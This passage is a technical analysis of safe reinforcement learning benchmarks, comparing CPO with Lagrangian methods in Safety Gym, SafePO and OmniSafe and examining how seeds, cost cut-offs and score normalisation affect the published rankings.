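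The Lagrangian methods did little better than CPO on Doggo in any useful sense, because they stayed near the cost limit but earned almost no return. A robot that stands still can do much the same, and the ranking rule places it above CPO wherever CPO exceeds the limit. Ray and colleagues write that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, although unconstrained PPO and TRPO both learned to walk. One possible reason is that early in training, a flailing robot incurs cost but earns little reward, so the penalty grows before the robot has much to gain from moving. The Doggo results therefore show that CPO failed to stay within the limit, but they are poor evidence that a Lagrangian method solves the constrained problem. The Point and Car results are better evidence, since both Lagrangian methods earned between 35 and 57 per cent of PPO's return there.

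CPO's normalized violation is smaller at level 2 than at level 1, but unconstrained agents incur much more cost at level 2, so the formula divides CPO's excess cost by a larger number. The smaller figure therefore does not necessarily mean that CPO performed better with more clutter.

TRPO-Lag's lead over PPO-Lag on Point is also smaller when each algorithm is compared with its own unconstrained version. TRPO-Lag kept about 39 per cent of TRPO's return, and PPO-Lag kept about 35 per cent of PPO's. Plain TRPO earned 1.436 times PPO's return on Point, so most of the lead came from TRPO suiting these tasks better, at least in this codebase.

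For groups with less computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six environments. Four of the six use Point and five are at level 1, so scores look better on the subset than on the full set. TRPO-Lag's return is 0.565 on the subset and 0.331 on the full set. But CPO's violation hardly changes, at 0.573.

### Why CPO exceeded the limit

Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks previously used to test CPO. Achiam (2021) gives the reasoning in more detail in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments indicated that CPO's estimate of the new policy's cost met the limit, but the real cost did not, so the estimate must have been wrong. This also makes a simple bug in the constrained update less likely, although a bug in the cost-advantage estimation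 code could produce the same pattern.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the difference between CPO and TRPO-Lag, because TRPO-Lag estimates advantages from the same kind of batches and makes similar errors. A plausible reason for the difference is that only TRPO-Lag accumulates a correction. Suppose every new policy has a cost 10 higher than estimated. CPO aims for 25 and gets 35. At the next update it measures the excess, aims for 25 and gets 35 again. At a cost of 35 and with a step size of 0.01, TRPO-Lag adds 0.1 to λ at every update, and λ keeps rising until the measured cost falls to 25, whatever caused the error. CPO's weight reacts quickly because it is computed afresh at each update, but it doesn't build up over successive updates to offset a repeated error.

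This explanation requires the errors to be mostly in one direction. That is plausible, because CPO chooses the step that looks best on one batch, and such a step will tend to look safer on that batch than it really is. But Ray and colleagues did not test the explanation by checking whether CPO's violation shrinks with larger batches or a smaller permitted policy change, so "approximation errors" remains a reasonable but unproven diagnosis.

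### The conflict with the 2017 results

Ray and colleagues say outright that their result contradicts the CPO paper. OpenAI called the findings preliminary in its release post, but also described them as "overturning a previous result in the field". In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had found CPO safer than a Lagrangian baseline on simulated locomotion tasks. The experimental details in Achiam's thesis show how much else differed between the two experiments:

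| | 2017 CPO experiments | 2019 Safety Gym experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5 | 18 |
| Steps per episode | 15 to 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes per batch | roughly 50 to 3,300 | 30 (60 for Doggo) |
| Cost limit | 0.1 to 10 | 25 |
| Learned failure predictor added to cost | in 4 of the 5 tasks | no |

CPO depends on a good estimate of cost, so the number of episodes in each batch matters. Dividing batch size by episode length gives about 200 episodes per batch on two of the 2017 tasks, both with the four-legged Ant robot. If episode costs vary equally widely, an average over 30 episodes has about 2.6 times the sampling error of an average over 200. CPO may have failed on Safety Gym partly because it had fewer episodes to learn from at each update, and not only because the tasks are harder.

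In 2017, CPO included a failure predictor, a learned estimate of upcoming danger. The predictor made the constrained quantity larger than the true cost, which acted as a safety margin. The 2019 experiment ran CPO without it, so it did not test the full 2017 algorithm. The comparison with the Lagrangian methods was still even, because Ray and colleagues describe no predictor for them either.

The Lagrangian baseline in the older 2017 comparison used the plain update for the multiplier, and Achiam and his co-authors tried only two step sizes, 0.001 and 0.01. They reported the larger one, which did better, but an even larger one might have improved the result further. The thesis describes slow adaptation as the key drawback of the Lagrangian approach in those experiments, and a larger step size would have reduced it. The comparison may therefore have understated the Lagrangian method, though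 two settings are too few to tell by how much.

### How far tuning and chance could change the result

Weak tuning could have hurt CPO in the 2019 experiment, just as it could have hurt the Lagrangian baseline in 2017. Achiam, who worked on both papers, writes in the background chapter of his thesis that reported differences between deep learning methods often come from subtle and undeclared differences in tuning. His involvement is some reassurance that CPO was tested fairly, since he knew the algorithm well and had no obvious reason to want it to fail.

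An easy remedy would have been to train CPO with a lower limit, such as 10, and still judge it against 25. CPO had return to spare, and a suitable margin might have brought its cost down to the limit. The 2019 data do not show whether its return would then have been higher or lower than TRPO-Lag's 0.331, which is the most important comparison. They compare a method over the limit with methods near it, not two methods at the same cost.

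Three seeds are too few to rank algorithms in a single environment, and the tables give averages without any measure of spread. These limits matter less for the main finding, because each average over the full set comes from 54 runs and the gap in violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is large for every robot and at both levels. The gap in return between PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag is much less certain.

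The experiment is therefore good evidence that CPO's theoretical guarantee did not keep it within the limit on Safety Gym at ordinary settings, and that a plain Lagrange multiplier could, though with much lower return. It is weak evidence that CPO is inferior in principle, and reruns in other codebases better show how much of the result was due to OpenAI's implementation. The experiment provides no evidence about most of the other alternatives, because PCPO, FOCOPS, CUP and P3O appeared later, and Ray and colleagues did not include RCPO, which already existed.

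### What came after

The result changed the direction of Achiam's research. His thesis covers CPO first, then Safety Gym, which exposed CPO's limits, and then the PID-Lagrangian method. He and his co-authors hoped this method would combine the reliability of a Lagrangian method across tasks with CPO's quick response. In the epilogue, he cautions that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed, but not whether a system is safe to deploy, because its hazards only crudely represent real ones.

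Researchers now mostly use newer code and tasks. OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* recommends Safety-Gymnasium for its experiments. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO) documentation, still gives the 2019 training lengths of 10 million steps, or 100 million for Doggo, and cites Safety Gym as the reason.

According to the README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, OpenAI stored the PPO reference values with the Safety Gym code so that others could compute normalised scores on the same scale. Those values apply to the old tasks, so a normalised return from 2019, such as 0.331, cannot be compared with the returns in the newer Safety-Gymnasium tables.

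## The SafePO and OmniSafe results on Safety-Gymnasium

In 2023 the Peking University group ran CPO, the Lagrangian methods and the newer alternatives on Safety-Gymnasium, using its two codebases, SafePO and OmniSafe. In both sets of results, the plain Lagrangian methods roughly match or beat CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP. CPO again tends to finish over the limit, though apparently by less than in 2019.

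### Two sets of results from one group

With SafePO, Ji and colleagues trained eight safe RL methods on all 40 navigation tasks and all six velocity tasks. Four are Lagrangian: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, RCPO and CPPO-PID, which is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. The other four are CPO, PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS. RCPO's settings show that it takes natural-gradient steps, so it is a second-order method in this benchmark. The policy networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, or 256 for the Ant and Doggo robots. Otherwise, the paper gives one group of settings per algorithm, not per task.

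The benchmark table in OmniSafe's documentation covers fewer tasks than SafePO but includes 16 safe methods. Its eight navigation tasks are Goal and Button with the Point and Car robots, at both levels, and its six velocity tasks are the same as SafePO's. It adds P3O, TRPO-PID and three pairs of methods that change the task itself, each pair consisting of a PPO and a TRPO version. Saute adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's observations. Simmer does too, but varies the budget during training. Early termination ends the episode once the agent has used up the budget. Each run lasts 10 million steps, in 500 batches of 20 episodes, and the published script uses five seeds. The cost limit is 25 in both benchmarks.

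The SafePO and OmniSafe tables come from largely the same team, and many of their figures are nearly identical. On CarGoal1 (the Car robot on the Goal task at level 1), TRPO-Lag has a return of 27.49 and a cost of 27.28 in SafePO, and 27.04 and 26.80 in OmniSafe. On PointGoal2, unconstrained PPO has a cost of 159.28 in both, so the tables very likely share some training runs or data.

Other entries differ greatly. CPPO-PID on CarGoal1 has a return of 1.00 and a cost of 61.71 in SafePO, but a return of 10.60 and a cost of 30.66 in OmniSafe. These differences show how much one group's results can vary. The entries that match may be the same data reported twice.

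### SafePO's 40 navigation tasks

Ji and colleagues mark the best policy for each task but do not add up the results. In the counts below, a method is within the limit on a task if its reported average cost is at most 25.00, and the best method is the one within the limit that has the highest return. The rule is strict, so a cost of 25.35 fails just as a cost of 160 does.

| Method | Within the limit, level 1 (of 20) | Within the limit, level 2 (of 20) | Average cost, level 1 | Best return within the limit (of 40) |
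|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 11 | 31 | 8 |
| RCPO | 7 | 9–10 | 33 | 7–8 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 7–8 | 30 | 2 |
| CPO | 8 | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| PCPO | 9 | 8 | 29 | 0 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 | 40 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 9 | 42 | 4 |

The ranges reflect one uncertain cost each for RCPO and CPPO-PID.

PPO-Lag stays within the limit most often, on 25 of the 40 tasks, and is the only method whose cost averages below 25 at level 1. CPO does so least often, on 15. Most methods exceed the limit on more than half of the tasks, and all of them exceed it on RacecarButton1.

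At level 1, a Lagrangian method has the best return within the limit on 14 of the 19 decided tasks, CPO on three and CUP on two. Half of the eight methods are Lagrangian, so they would be expected to win about half of the tasks if all methods were equally good. At level 2, they win only nine of 19, while FOCOPS wins four and CPO and CUP win three each, with one more task undecided. The Lagrangian advantage in this count therefore comes entirely from level 1, the easier level.

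Some of these wins mean very little, especially at level 2, where the winner often earns almost no return. TRPO-Lag wins CarButton2 with a return of −2.23 because every other method exceeds the limit. CUP wins DoggoGoal2 with a return of 0.28, while unconstrained PPO earns 42. The winner earns less than a tenth of PPO's return on at least seven level 2 tasks, compared with three at level 1.

The Circle results for Point and Car are also odd. On PointCircle1, PPO has a return of 55, and PPO-Lag, CUP and FOCOPS have returns between 45 and 47, while TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and CPPO-PID have returns between 90 and 94. The same gap appears on PointCircle2 and both levels of CarCircle, but not with the other three robots. A constraint cannot raise the best achievable return, so a constrained agent should not have a return 70 per cent higher than a well-trained unconstrained one. PPO may have settled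 on a poor policy, or the two groups of runs may have used different versions of the task. The type of policy step cannot be the whole explanation, because CPPO-PID uses the same type of step as PPO. Two of PPO-Lag's six best results come from these tasks, where the methods with higher returns were over the limit.

### Matched pairs

Comparing each alternative with the Lagrangian method that uses the same type of policy step removes some of this confusion. In the table below, a method beats its partner on a task if it is the only one of the two within the limit, or if both are within the limit and it has the higher return. If both are over the limit, the task counts for neither.

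| Pair | Level 1 wins | Level 2 wins | Total | Neither within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag v. CPO | 6–5 | 6–6 | 12–11 | 17 |
| TRPO-Lag v. PCPO | 8–3 | 8–4 | 16–7 | 17 |
| PPO-Lag v. CUP | 11–6 | 9–4 | 20–10 | 10 |
| PPO-Lag v. FOCOPS | 12–2 | 5–7 | 17–9 | 14 |

TRPO-Lag and CPO perform about equally well in the SafePO table, which is a much better result for CPO than in 2019. TRPO-Lag has a small advantage on the 17 tasks where both exceed the cost limit, with the lower cost on 11 of them. On CarGoal1, for instance, TRPO-Lag exceeds the limit by 2 and CPO by 16, and TRPO-Lag also has the higher return.

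PPO-Lag's lead over CUP is more convincing, although a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 20–10 about one time in ten. CUP also fails by large margins, with a cost of 137 on CarButton1 and 163 on PointGoal2. Three of the ten people who wrote the Safety-Gymnasium paper had also co-written the CUP paper, so they probably didn't implement CUP carelessly or want it to lose.

FOCOPS does badly at level 1 but slightly better than PPO-Lag at level 2. Several of its level 2 wins are tiny, such as 0.08 against 0.06 on DoggoGoal2, but on CarGoal2 it earns a reward of 3.28 against PPO-Lag's 0.59, with both within the limit. FOCOPS may be the alternative that most deserves another test against PPO-Lag on crowded tasks.

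### OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks

The table below shows OmniSafe's results under the same rule, with plain averages over the eight tasks. Unconstrained PPO has an average return of 25.8 and an average cost of 184.

| Method | Within the limit (of 8) | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 4.6 | 32.6 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| RCPO | 2 | 5.7 | 33.4 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
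| TRPO-PID | 4 | 6.5 | 24.0 |
| CPO | 0 | 7.8 | 40.1 |
| PCPO | 1 | 5.9 | 42.8 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 5.5 | 33.7 |
| CUP | 1 | 4.1 | 78.6 |
| P3O | 0 | −0.1 | 50.3 |
| PPO-Saute | 6 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
| TRPO-Saute | 5 | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| PPO-Simmer | 4 | 1.6 | 25.8 |
| TRPO-Simmer | 6 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| PPO, early termination | 8 | 8.8 | 23.8 |
| TRPO, early termination | 8 | 10.2 | 23.6 |

These figures are from the documentation. The OmniSafe paper (Ji et al.) gives different values for Saute and Simmer on CarGoal1. For example, it lists a return of −0.65 for PPO-Saute, while the documentation lists 7.12.

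Average return and cost separate TRPO-Lag from CPO better than the number of tasks within the cost limit does. TRPO-Lag is within the limit on only two tasks, but it exceeds the limit by less than 2 on three of the other six, including one with a cost of 25.10. CPO's smallest miss is almost 4. On average, TRPO-Lag has a slightly higher return than CPO and a cost 11 points lower. Since the two methods are a matched pair, this is the clearest result in favour of the Lagrangian method in either codebase. However, the averages depend heavily on the two level 1 Goal tasks, which account for most of the return for both methods.

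CPO nevertheless exceeds the limit by less than it did in 2019. By Ray and colleagues' normalised measure, its average violation on these eight tasks is about 0.16, compared with about 0.36 for both Point and Car in 2019. TRPO-Lag's average on the eight tasks is about 0.03. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the tasks are not identical, but it suggests that CPO's problem was not only a fault in OpenAI's code, and that the code, settings or tasks used in 2019 made CPO look worse.

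P3O has the worst result, meeting the cost limit on no task and averaging a slightly negative return. PPO-Lag has a higher return and a lower cost on average. These runs give no sign that a fixed penalty is easier to tune, as it was supposed to be. However, they used only one setting for κ, so the problem may lie in that setting rather than in the method.

Excluding the methods that change the task, a Lagrangian method has the best return within the limit on seven of the eight tasks, and FOCOPS has the best on the other. On CarButton1 and CarButton2, the best return within the limit is negative.

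PPO-Lag is within the cost limit on three of these eight tasks in both SafePO and OmniSafe, but only two of the three, CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, are the same. Its cost on CarButton1 is 11.87 in one table and 55.50 in the other. TRPO-Lag's cost on PointButton2 is just under the limit in SafePO, at 24.94, and just over it in OmniSafe, at 25.10.

### Early termination

Early termination stays within the limit on all eight navigation tasks and has the highest return of any method within the limit on seven. The TRPO version has the highest return on six of those and the PPO version on one. On the eighth task, PointGoal1, TRPO-PID earns 19.2 and the better early-termination agent earns 16.3.

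The early-termination method, which the OmniSafe team credits to a 2021 preprint by Sun and colleagues, uses no Lagrange multiplier. The simulator adds up the cost during each episode and stops the episode when the total reaches the limit, so the agent loses any reward it could still have earned. PPO or TRPO, trained on reward alone, therefore learns to avoid cost.

Some of the reported costs are exactly 25.00 with a spread of 0.00. Ji and colleagues explain in a footnote that this follows from the stopping rule. Every evaluated episode on those tasks ended because the agent had used up its cost budget, which happened to each version on five of the eight tasks. The agents there learned to collect as much reward as they could before being stopped, rather than to complete 1,000 steps safely.

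This makes the comparison with the other methods unfair. On PointGoal2, unconstrained PPO earns a return of 25.5 with a cost of 159 over 1,000 steps. If reward and cost accumulate evenly, it has earned 4.0 by the time its cost reaches 25, after about 157 steps. Among the 14 methods without early termination, the best return within the cost limit on that task is 1.67. By this estimate, an agent with no safety training that was stopped after 25 units of cost would beat all 14 methods on PointGoal2, and on five of the eight tasks overall.

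The early-termination agents do better than this hypothetical agent. On PointGoal2 they earn 6.1 and 8.6, so training teaches them something about avoiding cost. But agents trained with the other methods have to continue for the full episode, and on a crowded floor each further step risks more cost. Early termination limits the cost of every episode, not only the average. Whether that makes it the better method depends on whether the agent can stop safely, as a warehouse robot usually can but a car on a motorway cannot.

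The velocity tasks show the opposite behaviour, because an agent can avoid cost altogether by running a little slower. On Humanoid, both early-termination agents have a cost of 0.00 and a return of about 6,330, less than 5 per cent below PPO-Lag's 6,624. Losing the rest of a high-return episode is a heavy penalty, so these agents stay well away from the threshold, which is more cautious than the CMDP objective requires.

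### Velocity tasks

The methods differ much less on the velocity tasks. In SafePO, seven of the eight average between 53 and 61 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return, with CPPO-PID the highest, while PCPO averages 45 per cent. Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lag cuts PPO's cost by 98 per cent on these tasks and its return by 45 per cent, which matches their table. They call the differences in return between algorithms negligible, which is fair for most of the methods on most of the tasks.

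They also write that all the safe algorithms have average costs within the limit on velocity tasks. This is true of averages over the six tasks, but four of the 48 individual results exceed the limit: TRPO-Lag has a cost of 59.85 on Humanoid and 25.23 on HalfCheetah, and on Swimmer PPO-Lag has a cost of 27.68 and FOCOPS 32.62.

OmniSafe's table reports almost the same average cost for TRPO-Lag on Humanoid, 59.56, with a spread of ±117.37. Four runs with costs near 1 and a fifth near 294 would produce this average and spread. TRPO-Lag therefore probably stayed under the limit in most of its Humanoid runs and far exceeded it in one, rather than going slightly over every time. P3O also exceeds the limit, with a cost of 126 on Humanoid and 27.6 on HalfCheetah.

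In both SafePO and OmniSafe, a Lagrangian method has the highest return within the limit on four of the six tasks. In SafePO, CPPO-PID leads on HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Swimmer, TRPO-Lag leads on Walker2d, and CUP leads on Ant and Hopper. OmniSafe has the same leaders on Swimmer, Walker2d and Hopper, but PPO-Lag leads on Ant and Humanoid, and FOCOPS leads on HalfCheetah. Some of these leads are too small to show that one method is better. On Hopper in OmniSafe, for example, CUP, CPO and CPPO-PID all have returns between 1,713 and 1,716.

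Ji and colleagues also ran two multi-agent methods on eight velocity tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. MAPPO-Lag, the multi-agent version of PPO-Lag, is within the limit on seven tasks, and MACPO, the multi-agent version of CPO, is within it on four. Like PPO-Lag and CPO, the two are not a matched pair, but by the rule for matched pairs MAPPO-Lag would win 5–3.

### Oscillation during training

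Ji and colleagues also examined how much the cost oscillated during training, which final results do not show, by sorting episode costs into bands around the limit. PPO-Lag's costs were more often far above or far below the limit than CPO's. CPPO-PID had returns similar to PPO-Lag's, but its costs were far above the limit less often. Ji and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian methods oscillate more than projection-based ones, among which they count CPO, and that PID control reduces the oscillation.

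The final tables cannot test this directly, but the spreads in OmniSafe's table measure something related, which is how much the trained agents' costs vary between evaluations. Over the eight navigation tasks, the spread in cost averages about 55 for PPO-Lag, 16 for CPO and 15 for CPPO-PID, in line with both conclusions. However, it averages only 14 for TRPO-Lag, which should be less steady than CPO if a multiplier were what made the results unsteady.

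The results for the unconstrained algorithms suggest that the difference in spread between PPO-Lag and CPO comes from the policy step rather than the multiplier. Plain PPO has an average spread of 95 and plain TRPO one of 22, and neither uses a multiplier. PPO may be that much more erratic on these tasks, or the group may have calculated the spreads differently for the two families. Either way, the contrast between PPO-Lag and CPO is weak evidence about Lagrange multipliers in general. Comparing TRPO-Lag and CPO during training would be more informative.

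PID control has mixed effects on the final scores. In OmniSafe, it lowers the average navigation cost of TRPO-Lag from 28.7 to 24.0 and that of PPO-Lag from 32.6 to 30.2, but it also lowers the return of both. In SafePO, CPPO-PID does worse than plain PPO-Lag by the matched-pair rule, losing 18 navigation tasks and winning 9. Steadier training did not produce better final policies in SafePO, at least with the group's default controller settings.

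OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a page in the same documentation, classes PPO-Lag and CPO as "radical", meaning that they pursue high returns but commit more violations, and P3O and PCPO as "conservative". It reports that P3O has slightly lower returns and smaller swings in cost than PPO-Lag, and that CUP keeps most violations below the limit. These descriptions are based on all training episodes from four tasks, excluding points more than three standard deviations from the mean.

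On the eight navigation tasks, the group's own results contradict most of this. P3O ends with no useful return and a higher cost than PPO-Lag. CUP has the highest average cost of all 16 safe methods, more than three times the limit. PCPO does have a lower return than CPO, but its cost is slightly higher, not lower. Removing outliers from the plots may account for part of the difference, because rare episodes with very high cost raise the average sharply and filtering removes them first.

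### Second-order methods on navigation tasks

Ji and colleagues also conclude that second-order methods do worse than first-order methods on velocity tasks but better on navigation tasks, where they reach similar returns with fewer and smoother violations. The difference on velocity tasks comes mostly from PCPO. Without it, SafePO's second-order methods average 55 per cent of PPO's return on those tasks, and its first-order methods average 57 per cent.

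SafePO's final navigation results show nearly the reverse of the stated pattern. The four second-order methods are within the cost limit slightly less often than the four first-order ones, but three of them have clearly higher returns. At level 1, TRPO-Lag averages about twice PPO-Lag's normalised return, though its cost is also higher. The difference in return remains about twofold after excluding the odd results on the Circle tasks and on PointPush1, where RCPO's return is more than five times PPO's.

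OmniSafe offers a cleaner test because it has five methods in both PPO and TRPO versions: the plain Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, Saute, Simmer and early termination. In all five pairs, the TRPO version has the higher average return on the navigation tasks, and in four it also has the lower average cost. Second-order steps therefore seem to suit navigation in this codebase. This supports TRPO but not CPO or PCPO, because TRPO-Lag gets the same benefit from the policy step and has a higher average return and a lower average cost than either.

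## How far the published rankings can be trusted

Using new seeds or scoring the same runs differently could change the order of methods in a benchmark table. In the SafePO and OmniSafe results, random variation between seeds or the choice of scoring method could explain most of the gaps between close competitors. A few gaps are too large to explain this way, including CPO's higher cost than TRPO-Lag's on the Goal and Button tasks.

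### Chance in a single comparison

SafePO's tables give averages without spread, but OmniSafe's documentation gives a ± figure for every entry. On CarGoal1, CPO's average cost is 43.32 ± 14.35 and TRPO-Lag's is 26.80 ± 5.64, a gap of 16.5 that looks decisive.

Suppose that each ± is a standard deviation over five seeds. The standard error of the gap is then

√(14.35²/5 + 5.64²/5) ≈ 6.9.

With so few runs, a 95 per cent interval for CPO's disadvantage on this task extends about 2.5 standard errors either way, from −1 to 34. The true disadvantage could be anywhere from zero to twice what the table shows.

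PPO-Lag's return on the same task, 13.27 ± 9.26, is even less certain. On the same assumption, its interval runs from about 2 to 25 and includes the average returns of 11 of the other 15 safe methods.

The documentation does not make clear whether the ± figures cover five seeds. The caption does not define them, and the published script lists five seeds but names only the velocity tasks. Costs cannot be negative, and the standard deviation of five non-negative numbers cannot exceed √5, or about 2.24, times their average. FOCOPS's cost on CarGoal1 is 31.66 ± 93.51, a ratio of almost 3, so that spread must cover more than five values, probably individual episodes. However, CPO's cost on Humanoid is 0.18 ± 0.36, which is exactly what five runs would give if four had no cost and the fifth had 0.90.

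The spreads probably measure variation between whole runs for CPO and TRPO-Lag, but between episodes for FOCOPS and the other PPO-like methods. That would help explain why the PPO family looked so much more erratic than the TRPO family in this table. The 0.36 also implies that the group divided by five, not four, to calculate the standard deviation, so the standard error above should be 7.7.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty in final scores in *CRAX*, a set of eight safe reinforcement learning tasks. The tasks run on a graphics processor, fast enough for the team to train every method 20 times on each task at the easiest level. With two seeds, the 95 per cent interval around the average final score was about ±90 per cent of that average. It was ±40 per cent with three seeds and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the interval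 was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

Ji and colleagues mention three seeds in one of their SafePO comparisons, and Ray and colleagues also used three in 2019. If the 40 per cent figure applied to SafePO, CPO's cost of 40.71 on CarGoal1 could be anywhere from 24 to 57. The tasks differ, so this range is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to read much into any single row of the SafePO tables.

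### The effect of a hard cut-off

A policy whose true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25 will have a measured cost above 25 about half the time. Lagrangian methods push cost towards the limit, so they often fail if any measured cost above it counts as a failure. The next table shows how many of OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks each method passes at the actual limit and with tolerances of 10 and 20 per cent.

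| Method | Cost at most 25 | Cost at most 27.5 | Cost at most 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-PID | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| PPO-Lag | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| CPPO-PID | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| RCPO | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CUP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PCPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P3O | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The order among the Lagrangian methods depends on the cut-off. TRPO-PID leads at 25, TRPO-Lag at 27.5, and TRPO-PID again at 30, where it passes every task. But all five Lagrangian methods stay ahead of all five alternatives at every cut-off, so the failures of CPO and the other alternatives were not narrow.

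The ranking in CRAX depends on how strictly the cost limit is applied. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost is below 25. Their PID-Lagrangian method meets that limit in 79 per cent of cases, and its cost never exceeds 26.5. A 10 per cent tolerance would raise its share to 100 per cent and FOCOPS's from 83 to 96, which would move the PID method ahead of FOCOPS. P3O's share would rise from 71 to 92 per cent.

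Some researchers already avoid relying on one strict threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (2024) allows a soft margin when deciding whether a policy violates the limit. In offline safe reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded data, the usual protocol averages scores over three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for the Safety Gym tasks in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A soft margin only moves the cutoff, though, so a count of violations should always be reported with how far each policy exceeded the limit.

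### Return divided by cost

Ji and colleagues use a ratio of average return to average cost over ten tasks to compare SafePO with older codebases. Return is a fraction of PPO's, and cost is a fraction of the limit. A ratio is convenient, but it answers a different question from the CMDP, as their own figures for CarGoal1 illustrate:

| Method | Return | Cost | Return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.43 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
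| TRPO-Lag | 0.82 | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| RCPO | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

RCPO is the best of the three under the CMDP rule because it has the highest return within the limit. The ratio ranks it last, behind TRPO-Lag, which exceeds the limit. PPO-Lag ranks first largely because its cost is less than half the limit. The ratio also grows without bound as cost approaches zero, so an agent that barely moves can get an excellent score.

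### Normalising by PPO's return

Dividing by PPO's return gives misleading scores on tasks where PPO does badly. On PointPush1, PPO's return is only 0.82, so RCPO's return of 4.35 becomes a normalised return of 5.30, although there is no evidence that RCPO's policy is five times better than a competent one.

A single task, PointPush1, is enough to reverse the ranking of RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Over SafePO's 20 level 1 navigation tasks, RCPO's normalised return averages 0.78 and TRPO-Lag's 0.64. Without PointPush1, RCPO's average drops to 0.55 and TRPO-Lag's only to 0.63. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in PPO-normalised scores on Procgen, a collection of video games, where a few tasks dominated the average. They recommend scaling each task's scores between an estimated minimum and maximum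 instead.

### Judging only the end of training

Final scores leave out what happened during training. Safety Gym's 2019 cost rate covers the whole run, but low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones. Tomilin and colleagues count only the cost above the limit, average it over training and divide by the limit. With a limit of 25, a run that averages a cost of 50 per episode in the first half of training and 10 in the second scores 0.5, because costs below the limit count as zero and do not offset the earlier excess.

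Methods with similar final results can differ a lot in how much they violate the limit during training. On CRAX's Humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lag, its PID version and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but finished within it. P3O learned fastest on average over the eight tasks but tended to violate the limit most. The PID version violated it less than PPO-Lag on every task where either method exceeded it. This supports Stooke and colleagues' case for PID control more strongly than the final SafePO scores do.

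CPO may also look better when researchers judge the whole training run. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports two small control problems in which a primal-dual method violated the constraint significantly during training while CPO stayed safe. The 2019 result was the opposite, but these problems are much simpler, so CPO's cost estimates are presumably more accurate on them.

*CSPO* adds three measures of recovery: how often the cost is above the limit after the first 30 per cent of training, how long the agent takes to get back under it, and how much return the agent keeps in the meantime. These are useful, but CSPO is designed to recover quickly, so its developers had a reason to choose measures on which it would do well.

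### Recommended statistics

The standard reference on these problems is the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, who ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and then drew small samples from those runs. The samples varied so much that published scores from a handful of runs could put two algorithms in the wrong order. Their main recommendations are:

- **Interval estimates.** Resample the runs with replacement, separately for each task, and recompute the overall score. After many repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the recomputed scores form the interval. With only three runs per task, this interval is too narrow.
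- **Interquartile means.** Discard the lowest and highest quarter of all run scores and average the rest, so that a few extreme results cannot dominate.
- **Performance profiles.** For every possible score, plot the share of runs that exceed it.

They also advise against yes-or-no significance tests. An interval from −1 to 34 and one from 1 to 36 mean nearly the same thing, even though only the first contains zero.

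Taking the interquartile mean of the task averages deals well with the PointPush1 problem. It gives TRPO-Lag 0.58 and RCPO 0.50, with no need to decide which task to drop. Similarly, a performance profile of cost would show results at every cut-off, so there would be no need to choose between 25, 27.5 and 30.

For cost, however, the interquartile mean can discard the runs that matter most. In OmniSafe, a single bad run probably caused most of TRPO-Lag's average cost of about 60 on Humanoid. If so, the interquartile mean would be about 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting worst cases and the average over the worst part of the distribution for safety-critical tasks.

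Safe reinforcement learning papers have begun to follow this advice. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains each method with ten seeds and tests it on 10,000 episodes. It reports interquartile means with 95 per cent intervals, as well as the share of safe episodes and the largest violation. *SafeExplorer* (2026) also uses interquartile means over ten seeds. It states that the intervals overlap for two of the leads it prints in bold, including CPO's lead over SafeExplorer in avoiding falls with the Ant robot.

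*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares PPO-Lag with a modified version on a Bullet Safety Gym task, using three seeds and two training lengths. The modified version's average cost was slightly lower, at 34.7 against 36.1, but it did better in only four of the six matched pairs. The paper reports no detectable improvement, though a table of averages alone could have suggested a small one.

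### Which differences survive

Averaging over several tasks reduces the effect of chance, because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel out. The next table gives the difference between each Lagrangian method and its matched alternative, as a mean over OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks. The ± figures are approximate 95 per cent margins, calculated as if every reported spread were a standard deviation over five independent runs.

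| Comparison | Difference in cost | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag minus CPO | −11.4 ± 8.1 | 0.2 ± 1.0 |
| TRPO-Lag minus PCPO | −14.0 ± 10.8 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |
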